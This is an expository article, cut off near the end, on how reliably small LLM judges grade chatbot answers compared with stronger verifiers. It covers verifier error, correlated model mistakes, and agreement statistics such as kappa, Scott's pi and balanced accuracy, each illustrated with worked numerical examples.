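# How reliable LLM judges are against a stronger verifier, and how agreement changes with judge size

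## Judges, verifiers and policies

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of other models. Developers use them because open-ended answers have no answer key that a simple program could check them against, and because human grading is slow and expensive. The best models are also expensive, so developers commonly use a small, cheap model to grade everything and a better grader for only a sample.

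The experiment in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) closely matches the case of a team that can grade all 5,000 of a chatbot's answers with a cheap model but can afford a strong grader for only 250. Landesberg and Narayan collected answers from five systems to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored every answer. GPT-5, which costs about sixteen times as much, supplied the scores that they treated as correct. They calculate that grading all 25,000 answers costs $55 with GPT-5 and $3.50 with the small model, while grading a 5% sample of one system's answers (250 grades) with GPT-5 costs 55 cents.

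A team might well pay the $55. But Landesberg and Narayan use GPT-5 as a stand-in for human raters or product outcomes, and human ratings cost much more. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts human evaluation at $5 a judgment, which comes to $25,000 for the 5,000 answers of a single system and $1,250 for the sample of 250. *Who Drifted* (2026) divides the work the same way between two models, with no humans. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite scores every item, and a stronger model provides the scores used to correct it.

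### What a judge receives and returns

A judge is a language model together with its grading prompt and settings. The prompt and settings change the verdicts, so naming only the model is an incomplete description of the judge. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, count each pairing of a model with a prompt as a separate judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, combined ten models with three prompts and four rating scales to make 120 judges for one rating task. Changing only the rating scale moved a judge's average error by as much as 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

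The judge receives instructions, the user's question, one or more answers and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a verdict, usually with a short explanation, in a fixed format that a program can read. Small models can fail to produce this format. Biskupski and Kleber asked 37 models for a verdict and an explanation in JSON, a standard data format, and dropped the seven that produced valid JSON in fewer than 90% of their replies. Nearly all of the seven had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Other studies, such as *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), keep such models and count every unreadable verdict as a mistake, so a low score for a tiny judge may partly reflect formatting errors.

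Verdicts come in three formats. The simplest is a score for one answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues told their judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then rate the answer from 1 to 10. Landesberg and Narayan used a scale of 0 to 100. A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is also a score, with only two possible values.

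In another format, the judge compares two answers to the same question and returns A, B or a tie. Judges often favour the answer that appears first in the prompt, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Comparison can separate answers that are too close for scores to tell apart, but the number of comparisons grows quickly as systems are added. Five systems make ten pairs per prompt, so 5,000 prompts require 50,000 comparisons, or 100,000 in both orders, against 25,000 single scores.

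The remaining format is a yes or no for each criterion of a rubric, a checklist that usually comes from an expert in the field. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, has a judge and human experts each mark whether a criterion is present in the answer, then compares their marks criterion by criterion. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that health applications use rubrics too. Because each answer gets many verdicts, a judge can be right on most of them and still get the total wrong if its few mistakes are all in the same direction.

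A judge's scores for two answers can be converted into a choice between them, where the higher score wins and equal scores tie. Zheng and colleagues did this to compare their scoring judge with human votes. Scores can't be recovered from a choice, because the judge may have picked the better of two bad answers.

### Verifiers and policies

The verifier is the more trusted and more expensive grader that studies compare a judge against. It can be a group of people, a panel of models, one strong model or an exact checker such as a set of unit tests for code. Other names for it are the oracle, the reference, the gold label and the ground truth. Verifier is a role, so the same model can be the verifier in one study and the judge in another. GPT-5 is the verifier in Landesberg and Narayan, and the same version is the judge in Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions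 Fail*, where stored reference scores are the verifier.

A policy is the system that produces the answers. It can be a model with its prompt and settings, or one checkpoint (a saved version) of a model in training. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation; here the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer. Different policies can use the same model. Of the five policies in Landesberg and Narayan, three run on Llama 3.3 70B: one with the standard instructions, one with the same instructions and a different random seed, and one with altered instructions. The fourth policy is the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the fifth gives bad answers on purpose.

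The policy mean is the average score that a grader gives to one policy's answers over a set of prompts. Write J(x, a) for the judge's score of answer a to prompt x, and V(x, a) for the verifier's. If the policy answers the prompts x₁, …, xₙ with a₁, …, aₙ, then

judge's policy mean = (1/n) Σ J(xᵢ, aᵢ)

verifier's policy mean = (1/n) Σ V(xᵢ, aᵢ)

Both sums are over the same answers, and the mean gap is the first mean minus the second. For comparisons instead of scores, the natural average is the win rate against a fixed opponent. For rubrics, it is the average share of criteria met, often weighted.

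Landesberg and Narayan distinguish between using policy means to rank policies and using them to report a level, for instance to check whether a system clears a threshold for release. A judge that scores every policy five points too high still ranks them correctly, even though every level is wrong.

### Size, price and capability

Judge size is the number of parameters, or numerical weights, that the judge learns in training. The 21 judges of Cao and colleagues range from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. A judge's size is a poor guide to its cost or skill, and its cost is a poor guide to its skill, though writers often treat the three as interchangeable.

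A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active, because it divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). In the name Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 122B means 122 billion parameters in total, and A10B means about 10 billion are active at a time. Cao and colleagues rank their judges by the total, which must fit in memory, but the amount of computation depends on the active count.

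A model with more total parameters can need less computation per token. A standard approximation, which *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) uses for open models, is two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token generated. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026) includes two kinds of Qwen model that differ in this way. One is dense, meaning that it uses all of its 27.8 billion parameters on every token, and it needs about 56 billion operations per token. The other has 35 billion parameters but uses only roughly 3 billion on each token, so it needs about 6 billion operations, about a ninth as many.

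Many commercial models have no published parameter count. Biskupski and Kleber list the sizes of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 as "unknown". *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives release dates and prices for its judges, including $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-4o and $0.15 for GPT-4o-mini. Outsiders can estimate the size of closed models only from price or product tier. GPT-4o-mini is presumably the smaller model, but the seventeenfold price difference does not imply that GPT-4o has seventeen times as many parameters.

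Among open models, whose sizes and prices are both public, a larger model can cost less than a smaller one. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) lists a price of $1.56 per million output tokens for Qwen3.5-27B and $0.18 for gpt-oss-120b, which has more than four times as many parameters.

The cost of a verdict also depends on how many tokens the judge writes, not just the price per token. Reasoning models write long working before they answer, and providers bill that working as output. In *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026), the same 80,000 judgments under one setup cost $17.97 with Gemini and $74.47 with Qwen, whose output was 70–90% reasoning. A higher effort setting does not reliably cost more. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview graded conversations in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), a thousand calls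 cost $2.81 at medium effort and $1.91 at high effort, because the model wrote more at medium.

Capability is how well a model does the task, and only a test on that task measures it. Cost is a fair first guess at capability. Across 17 models that ranked the possible shapes of molecules in *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, total cost and accuracy rose together (R² = 0.82). There were large exceptions, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 0.23 for $1.20, and GPT-5, which scored 0.19 for $18.41. For grading, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) concludes that architecture and training matter more than parameter count. It compares models from different makers, so it doesn't show how much size matters within one family.

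### The 2023 comparison with human graders

LLM judges became standard largely because of a study in which Zheng and colleagues proposed GPT-4 as a grader and tested it against people. Before 2023, automatic grading of free text mostly meant counting the words that an answer shared with a reference text, which works poorly when many different answers are good. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, as did 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, who cast around 3,000 votes.

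On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 and a human picked the same winner 85% of the time, and two humans did so 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. When both are included and counted as ties, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. On the second part of the questions, counted the same way, two humans agreed slightly more often than GPT-4 and a human did (67% versus 66%). None of these rates is corrected for chance agreement, which is 50% without ties and 33% with them.

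GPT-4's 85% agreement with human judges was persuasive because two people agreed with each other only 81% of the time. Replacing the second person with GPT-4 therefore seemed to lose nothing, and GPT-4 is faster and cheaper, and it gives a written reason for each verdict. GPT-4 grading was adopted quickly. In the same month, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added a GPT-4-graded MT-Bench score to the site's public ranking, next to the ratings from human votes.

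The result covers only one strong model, general chat questions, and six systems of very unequal quality. The large differences in quality raised the overall agreement between GPT-4 and humans, which was about 70% for systems close in quality and nearly 100% for those far apart. But papers still cite the study's headline figure of "over 80%" to justify using LLM judges in general, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* did so in October 2026. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge had explicitly validated it against human judgment.

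### Three questions about a cheap judge

The team with 5,000 answers needs different things from its judge depending on how it uses the grades. If it acts on single verdicts, for example by deleting every answer the judge marks as wrong, the judge needs to give the same verdict as the verifier on each answer. If it reports how good the chatbot is, the judge needs to give the policy the same average grade as the verifier does. The averages can match even when the two disagree on many answers, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the chatbot drafts several answers to each prompt and the user sees only the one with the top score, the judge needs to pick the same best answer as the verifier would.

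## How far the reference verifier can be trusted

All three comparisons treat the verifier's grades as correct, but verifiers also make mistakes, so a disagreement alone doesn't show whether the judge or the verifier is wrong. How much the verifier's mistakes affect the comparisons depends on how often it makes them and whether the judge makes the same ones.

### What each kind of verifier gets wrong

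An exact checker, such as a set of unit tests or an answer key, takes almost no resources to run once built, but it may test only part of what people care about. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models proposed formulas for scientific data, and a program measured how well each formula predicted data that the model had not seen. On a nuclear physics task, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. In pairs of formulas for the same task, the one with the better fit was also the more scientifically valid 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

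Human experts can assess qualities that no program can test, but they are slow. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 person-hours to label whether outputs met 2,458 rubric criteria, or roughly 12 minutes per criterion. This included labelling each criterion a second time independently and resolving disagreements. The two groups of labellers disagreed on 9.6% of the criteria.

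A single strong model is much cheaper. At the prices Landesberg and Narayan report, GPT-5 grades 5,000 chatbot answers for $11. But a single model's mistakes tend to be consistent, so repeating the grading doesn't remove them. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini graded the same criteria eight times and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of them, but a model that always makes the same mistake would score 100% on this measure. Peng and colleagues also took a majority vote over repeated verdicts from one model. Accuracy rose over the first three to five votes and then changed little, because voting removes only random errors.

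A panel combines several strong models, usually from different companies, and costs as much as running all of them. It improves on a single model only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

### How accurate frontier models are

Peng and colleagues built the RuVerBench benchmark to measure how well models check rubric criteria. Each of 18 models received one output and one criterion at a time and answered whether the output met the criterion. The outputs were research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400 tokens. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of met criteria the model accepts and the percentage of unmet criteria it rejects, so a model that always answers yes scores 50.

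On research reports, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7 and the human labellers scored 94.5. On coding, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 and the humans scored 90.5. This comparison favours the humans because the final labels differ from a group's own labels only where the two groups disagreed. If both groups made the same mistake, it counts as correct, and a model that avoided it is marked wrong.

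The models mostly erred by accepting an output that met only part of a criterion or by demanding something the criterion did not ask for. Which error was more common depended on the model and the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding and lenient on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding and strict on facts and formatting in reports. A verifier can therefore be too strict on one task and too lenient on another, which makes its policy means too low on the first and too high on the second.

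The verifier's accuracy also depends on how it is prompted. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria into one call, every model they tested lost accuracy on coding, often by ten points or more, while accuracy on the shorter research reports barely changed. Requiring explicit and complete evidence in the prompt lowered Kimi K2.6's coding score by 9.2 points but raised Qwen3.5-27B's by 11.8.

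### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that every verdict is yes or no and that one of the two is correct. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy, the share of items on which its verdict is correct, and let *v* be the verifier's. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the judge is no more likely to be wrong where the verifier is wrong than anywhere else. Then both are right on a share *av* of the items, and both are wrong on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*). Two wrong yes/no verdicts on the same item must be the same verdict, so both cases count as agreement:

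agreement = *av* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*)

Suppose a judge has 90% accuracy, a verifier has 92%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 82.8% of items and both are wrong on 0.8%, so they agree on 83.6%. A team that takes the verifier as correct would conclude that the judge is wrong 16.4% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Even a perfect judge would score only 92%, because it would disagree with the verifier on every item the verifier gets wrong.

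If the team knows *v*, and errors really are independent, it can work back to the judge's accuracy:

*a* = (agreement + *v* − 1) / (2*v* − 1)

In practice some errors overlap. Let *s* be the share of items that both graders get wrong. They disagree where exactly one of them is wrong, which is a share (1 − *a* − *s*) + (1 − *v* − *s*) of the items, so

agreement = *a* + *v* − 1 + 2*s*

With the judge still 90% accurate and the verifier 92%, independent errors give *s* = 0.008 and agreement of 0.836, as before. If the judge makes all of the verifier's mistakes and a few of its own, *s* is 0.08 and agreement rises to 0.98, although the judge is no more accurate. If the two never err on the same item, agreement falls to 0.82.

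The verifier's mistakes can make a judge's agreement rate higher or lower than its accuracy. A judge that agrees with a 92%-accurate verifier on 83.6% of items could have an accuracy as low as 75.6%, if it repeats every mistake the verifier makes, or as high as 91.6%, if it repeats none. Agreement can exceed the verifier's accuracy only if the judge shares some of the verifier's mistakes.

### Shared mistakes

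Language models learn from similar data, which is a reason to expect their mistakes to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly have ten options, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

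Models from the same company matched more often, but only by 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Pairs of accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. Picking a verifier from another company therefore avoids only a small part of the overlap. Landesberg and Narayan did not avoid even that part, because their judge and verifier are both OpenAI models.

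These overlaps affect grading when the grader has no answer key. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key to mark the other models. Each such judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it couldn't give credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A strong model used as the verifier would have the same problem. Most of the policies it grades are weaker than it is, so its policy means would tend to be too high.

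In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges graded free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions as correct or incorrect without seeing the solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama 51%. The judge accepted far too many answers from both models and ranked them in the wrong order.

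All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Goel and colleagues controlled for the graded model's accuracy, since similar models might also be better ones. The correlation between similarity and marks remained, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes it harder to find a strong verifier whose mistakes differ from the judge's.

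*No Free Labels*, a study with 1,200 human-labelled answers, points to the same weakness. According to a summary in *Enterprise AI Analysis*, judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, and agreed much better with people when given a correct answer written by a human.

Rubric criteria reduce the problem, probably because they specify what to look for. On RuVerBench, the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. Peng and colleagues call this surprisingly low, but it is still more than chance would produce. If overlap means the number of mistakes two models share divided by the number that either makes, independent errors at these models' accuracies would overlap by about 4% on research reports and 7% on coding.

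This much overlap raises agreement only modestly. Two graders that are each 92% accurate would agree on 85.3% of items if their errors were independent, and on 88.4% if their errors overlapped by 16%. But these three models come from different companies, and a small judge may share more mistakes with a larger model from its own family.

### Panels and their voting rules

The case for using a panel of verifiers depends on their errors being independent. Three verifiers that are each 92% accurate and err independently would be right 98.2% of the time by majority vote. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel costs three times as much as a single verifier and is still right only 92% of the time.

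Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check models during training. They measured the accuracy of candidate judges against the panel's majority vote on whether an answer met a criterion. They counted a judge as wrongly giving credit only when all three panel members rejected the criterion. This count is cautious because it leaves out cases where the panel was split.

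The rule for combining the panel's verdicts changes the policy mean. Each member's verdicts matched those of the other two 95–97% of the time, but the detailed figures for medical answers imply that the panel split two to one on about 11% of the criteria. Compared with the majority rule, counting a criterion as met only when all three members accept it would lower the average share of criteria met by about 5 points. Counting it as met when at least one member accepts it would raise the average by about 6 points. The members also differ in strictness. Gemini 3 Pro alone would give a mean about 5 points higher than GPT-5.4 alone, so a cheap judge whose mean is 5 points from the verifier's may be no further off than one frontier model is from another.

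Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as passed or failed. They report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail". F1 for "pass" combines the share of the grader's passes that the experts also passed with the share of the experts' passes that the grader also passed, and F1 for "fail" is calculated the same way. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, which Mahmoud and colleagues say is within the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. The unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, so combining three models brought no visible gain over using one.

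GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that they used as a judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1 against the same experts, which makes it about as close to the experts as the panel's members are. Yet when Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with the panel's majority on another set of answers, it disagreed on 8% of the criteria. Those disagreements would all usually be counted as the judge's errors, but the expert labels give no reason to think that the panel was right in most of them. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5 against the experts, which confirms that it is a weaker judge. Comparing judges with the panel can reliably separate a poor judge from a good one, but it can't measure the accuracy of a judge that is about as good as the panel's own members.

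The experts' check used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but the panel mainly graded a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues also say they can't rule out mistakes that the panel shares with the judges it checks.

### How closely experts agree with each other

When experts disagree, no judge can agree with all of them. Researchers therefore often compare how well a judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other, as Zheng and colleagues did for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for three grading tasks in their study of scientific laws. Five experts graded the same items as the judge without seeing its verdicts. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

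| Grading task | Judge | Same verdict as the experts' majority | Kappa, judge and majority | Kappa, pairs of experts: average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the formula match the published law? | GPT-4.1 | 89% | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.62–0.88) |
| Does the formula meet a validity criterion? | GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) |
| How much of a hidden law does the formula recover? (five levels) | GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 0.84 | 0.84 (0.74–0.90) |

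Agreement in the last row depends heavily on the measure. The judge and the experts chose the same level only 67% of the time but were within one level of each other 98.5% of the time, and the version of kappa used for this task penalises near misses only lightly.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The comparison slightly favors the judges, because it measures them against the majority of five experts and measures the experts against each other. The majority is steadier than any single expert, so it is easier to agree with. Against individual experts, the judges' kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. On the validity criteria, the judge reached only the bottom of the human range, even when compared with the majority.

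A judge that matches the human level of agreement may also make different kinds of mistakes from people. Different experts tend to err in different directions, so averaging their judgments cancels some of the error, but a single model with the same kappa can be consistently too lenient.

### When more than one rating is defensible

The accuracy formula assumes each item has one correct verdict. But for some questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, reasonable people can defend either answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what agreement measures in such cases. It distinguishes forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, from a response set, where a rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

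People and the judge might both accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" for a borderline comment. If they must choose one, the people might pick "not toxic" and the judge "toxic", so their forced choices disagree although their response sets are identical. Two graders can also pick the same option when only one of them would have accepted the other option too. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices are enough to recover the response sets only if the options cover every case, for instance by including "maybe" for raters who find both answers reasonable.

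Assumptions about which other answers raters would have accepted can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial models on online comments that people had rated "very toxic", "toxic", or "not toxic or hard to say". They measured how often each model's decision to keep or remove a comment would match the human raters' decision. Assuming that no rater who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human decision on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. Assuming that 40% of those raters would also have accepted "toxic", Sonnet matched on 42% and Mistral Small on 100%. We can't tell from the ratings which assumption is right, because each rater could give only one answer.

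The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

Benchmark builders can leave out ambiguous items. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, so RuVerBench measures agreement on relatively clear questions. Its two groups of human labellers still disagreed on almost a tenth of them. A team that grades real chatbot answers can't discard the ambiguous ones. It can collect more ratings for each item, since in simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a single forced-choice rating led to a different decision from the one the whole population of raters would give on 30% of items. The team can also give raters a complete set of options.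 In the same simulations, one rating per item with a complete set was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings with an incomplete set.

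## Measuring agreement on single answers

The usual measure of a judge on single answers is its agreement rate, the share of answers on which it gives the same verdict as the verifier. A judge can have a high agreement rate and still pass most of the bad answers. In the invented example below, a judge and a verifier each pass or fail the same 1,000 answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
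|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Verifier fails | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The judge and the verifier agree on 780 + 80 = 860 answers, so the agreement rate is 0.86. But a judge that passed every answer would agree with the verifier on 800, a rate of 0.80.

The false-positive rate is the share of verifier-rejected answers that the judge accepts. Here it is 120 out of 200, or 60%, so a team using this judge to delete bad answers would keep more than half of them. The false-negative rate is the share of verifier-accepted answers that the judge rejects, here 20 out of 800, or 2.5%. The agreement rate combines both kinds of error but gives most of the weight to good answers, because there are 800 of them and only 200 bad ones.

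Neither error rate is much use alone, because each ignores the other kind of mistake. For example, a judge that rejects every answer has a false-positive rate of zero. Error rates also need more data than the agreement rate. If 80% of a chatbot's answers are good, a verified sample of 250 contains only about 50 bad ones on which to measure the false-positive rate. A measured rate of 60% would then have a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

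### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement rate with the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose the judge still passed 90% of answers and the verifier 80%, but each picked them at random. Both would pass 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the answers and both would fail 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so they would agree on 74%. Kappa is the improvement over this figure as a share of the largest possible improvement:

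kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.46

Kappa doesn't measure the direction of the errors. If the judge and the verifier swapped places in the table, kappa would still be 0.46, but the judge would be too strict instead of too lenient.

Scott's pi uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each grader's own pass rate, so it treats some of the judge's leniency as part of the baseline. Pi assumes that both graders share one pass rate, the average of the two, which is 85% here. Chance agreement is then 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and pi is 0.45. Pi equals kappa when the two pass rates are the same and falls further below it as they move apart.

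Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For two graders who give yes/no verdicts on every item, it is almost identical to pi, and both are 0.45 here. Its advantage is that it works with any number of graders and with missing verdicts, and it can count a near miss on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a large one. The researcher chooses how much smaller, so two alphas are comparable only if they weight disagreements the same way.

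Pearson correlation, used mostly for numerical scores, measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with the verifier's in a straight-line relationship. It ignores any constant difference between them, so a judge that scores every answer exactly 20 points too high still has a perfect correlation of 1. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), models graded student essays from 1 to 6. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the target scores but were off by 0.48 points on average. A correlation over many prompts can also be high because some prompts are easier than others, even if the judge can't rank several answers to the same prompt.

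| Statistic | Value for the 1,000 answers | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.86 | Chance agreement, and the direction of the errors |
| False-positive rate | 0.60 | Mistakes on good answers |
| False-negative rate | 0.025 | Mistakes on bad answers |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | The direction of the errors, and part of the difference in pass rates |
| Scott's pi | 0.45 | The direction of the errors |
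| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | The direction of the errors |
| Pearson correlation (pass = 1, fail = 0) | 0.50 | Constant differences and stretched scales |

### The share of good answers changes kappa

Kappa depends on the share of answers that the verifier passes as well as on the judge. The next table varies only that share, with the judge's error rates fixed at 60% and 2.5%.

| Share of good answers | Agreement rate | Kappa |
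|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.19 |

When 99% of the answers are good, two graders who pass nearly everything would agree 96% of the time by chance. Agreement can then exceed chance by at most 4 percentage points, and a handful of mistakes can erase most of that margin. When only 20% of the answers are good, most are bad answers, which this judge tends to get wrong.

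For this reason, kappas from different datasets are not directly comparable. A better judge, with a false-positive rate of 30% instead of 60%, would have a kappa of 0.33 on the dataset with 99% good answers, which is lower than the worse judge's 0.46 on the original 1,000 answers.

Kappa can be negative even when agreement is high. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, two annotators gave one aspect of the summaries the same rating 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. But kappa was −0.11, because nearly all the ratings fell in one category.

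### Thirteen judges on trivia questions

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that percent agreement can mislead. The study used a task on which people rarely disagree, so that almost every disagreement between a judge and people would be the judge's mistake. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and thirteen judges (eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs) used reference answers to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. On a sample of 1,200 answers, individual human graders matched the majority verdict of three people 98.5% of the time.

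Most judges had high percent agreement with people, which made them hard to tell apart by that measure. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of answers, but its Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59. Averaged over the nine models being judged, it passed 83% of answers, while people passed 70%. For answers from the chat version of Llama 2 13B, it passed 83% and people passed 57%.

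The three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, had pi values of 0.87 or 0.88. Thakur and colleagues report that even these judges gave scores up to 5 points away from the human scores, but their full results include a larger difference. Llama 3.1 70B passed 64.75% of the answers from Llama 2 13B chat, while people passed 56.5%.

With yes/no verdicts, two graders' averages can differ by at most the share of answers on which they disagree. At 95% agreement, the averages differ by 5 percentage points if every disagreement goes in the same direction, and not at all if the disagreements cancel. Neither the agreement rate nor pi shows how far the disagreements cancel.

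A judge with low agreement can still put models in the right order. Mistral 7B had a pi of 0.66, but its ranking of the nine models had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral 7B was too lenient with all nine models, by broadly similar amounts.

Thakur and colleagues recommended reporting pi as well as percent agreement. They switched from kappa, which they used in an earlier version, because its baseline partly adjusts for differences between graders. But the formula for pi in their appendix uses Cohen's chance agreement, so the published values may be kappas. For the best judges, whose pass rates are close to the human ones, pi and kappa would be nearly equal.

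### What later studies report

No single statistic has replaced percent agreement. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, list recent studies that use percent agreement, kappa, pi, alpha and several kinds of correlation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement together with alpha and kappa, which correct for chance agreement, because nearly every verdict in safety grading can be "no". This lowers alpha and kappa even when judges usually agree.

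Some researchers replace kappa with Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses it for search results, most of which are irrelevant to any given query. AC1 avoids kappa's sharp drop in such cases, but it can greatly overrate a judge. On the 1,000 answers above, AC1 is 0.81, and it would still be 0.76 for a judge that passed every answer without reading it.

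*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad ones. Peng and colleagues used this measure on RuVerBench. The judge in the example is right on 97.5% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones, so its balanced accuracy is about 69%, regardless of the share of good answers.

The choice of statistic can change which judge a team picks. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, 8.3% of which were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses. The second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

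They prefer balanced accuracy because it determines how well a judge can separate two policies. If the judge's error rates are the same for both policies, the measured difference in pass rates is the true difference multiplied by (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate). This factor is 0.375 for the judge in the example, so a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 3.75 points.

Balanced accuracy still doesn't show which type of error is more common, since a judge with the two error rates reversed would get the same score. The safest practice is to publish the four counts in the first table. Anyone can calculate all the statistics from them and see how many bad answers the false-positive rate is based on.

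### Running the same judge again

These statistics usually compare one run of the judge with the verifier, but a second run on the same answer can give a different verdict because language models normally choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. This randomness limits how often the judge can agree with the verifier. If the judge gives its most common verdict on each answer only 86% of the time on average, a single run will match the verifier's verdicts at most 86% of the time on average, even if the most common verdict is always right.

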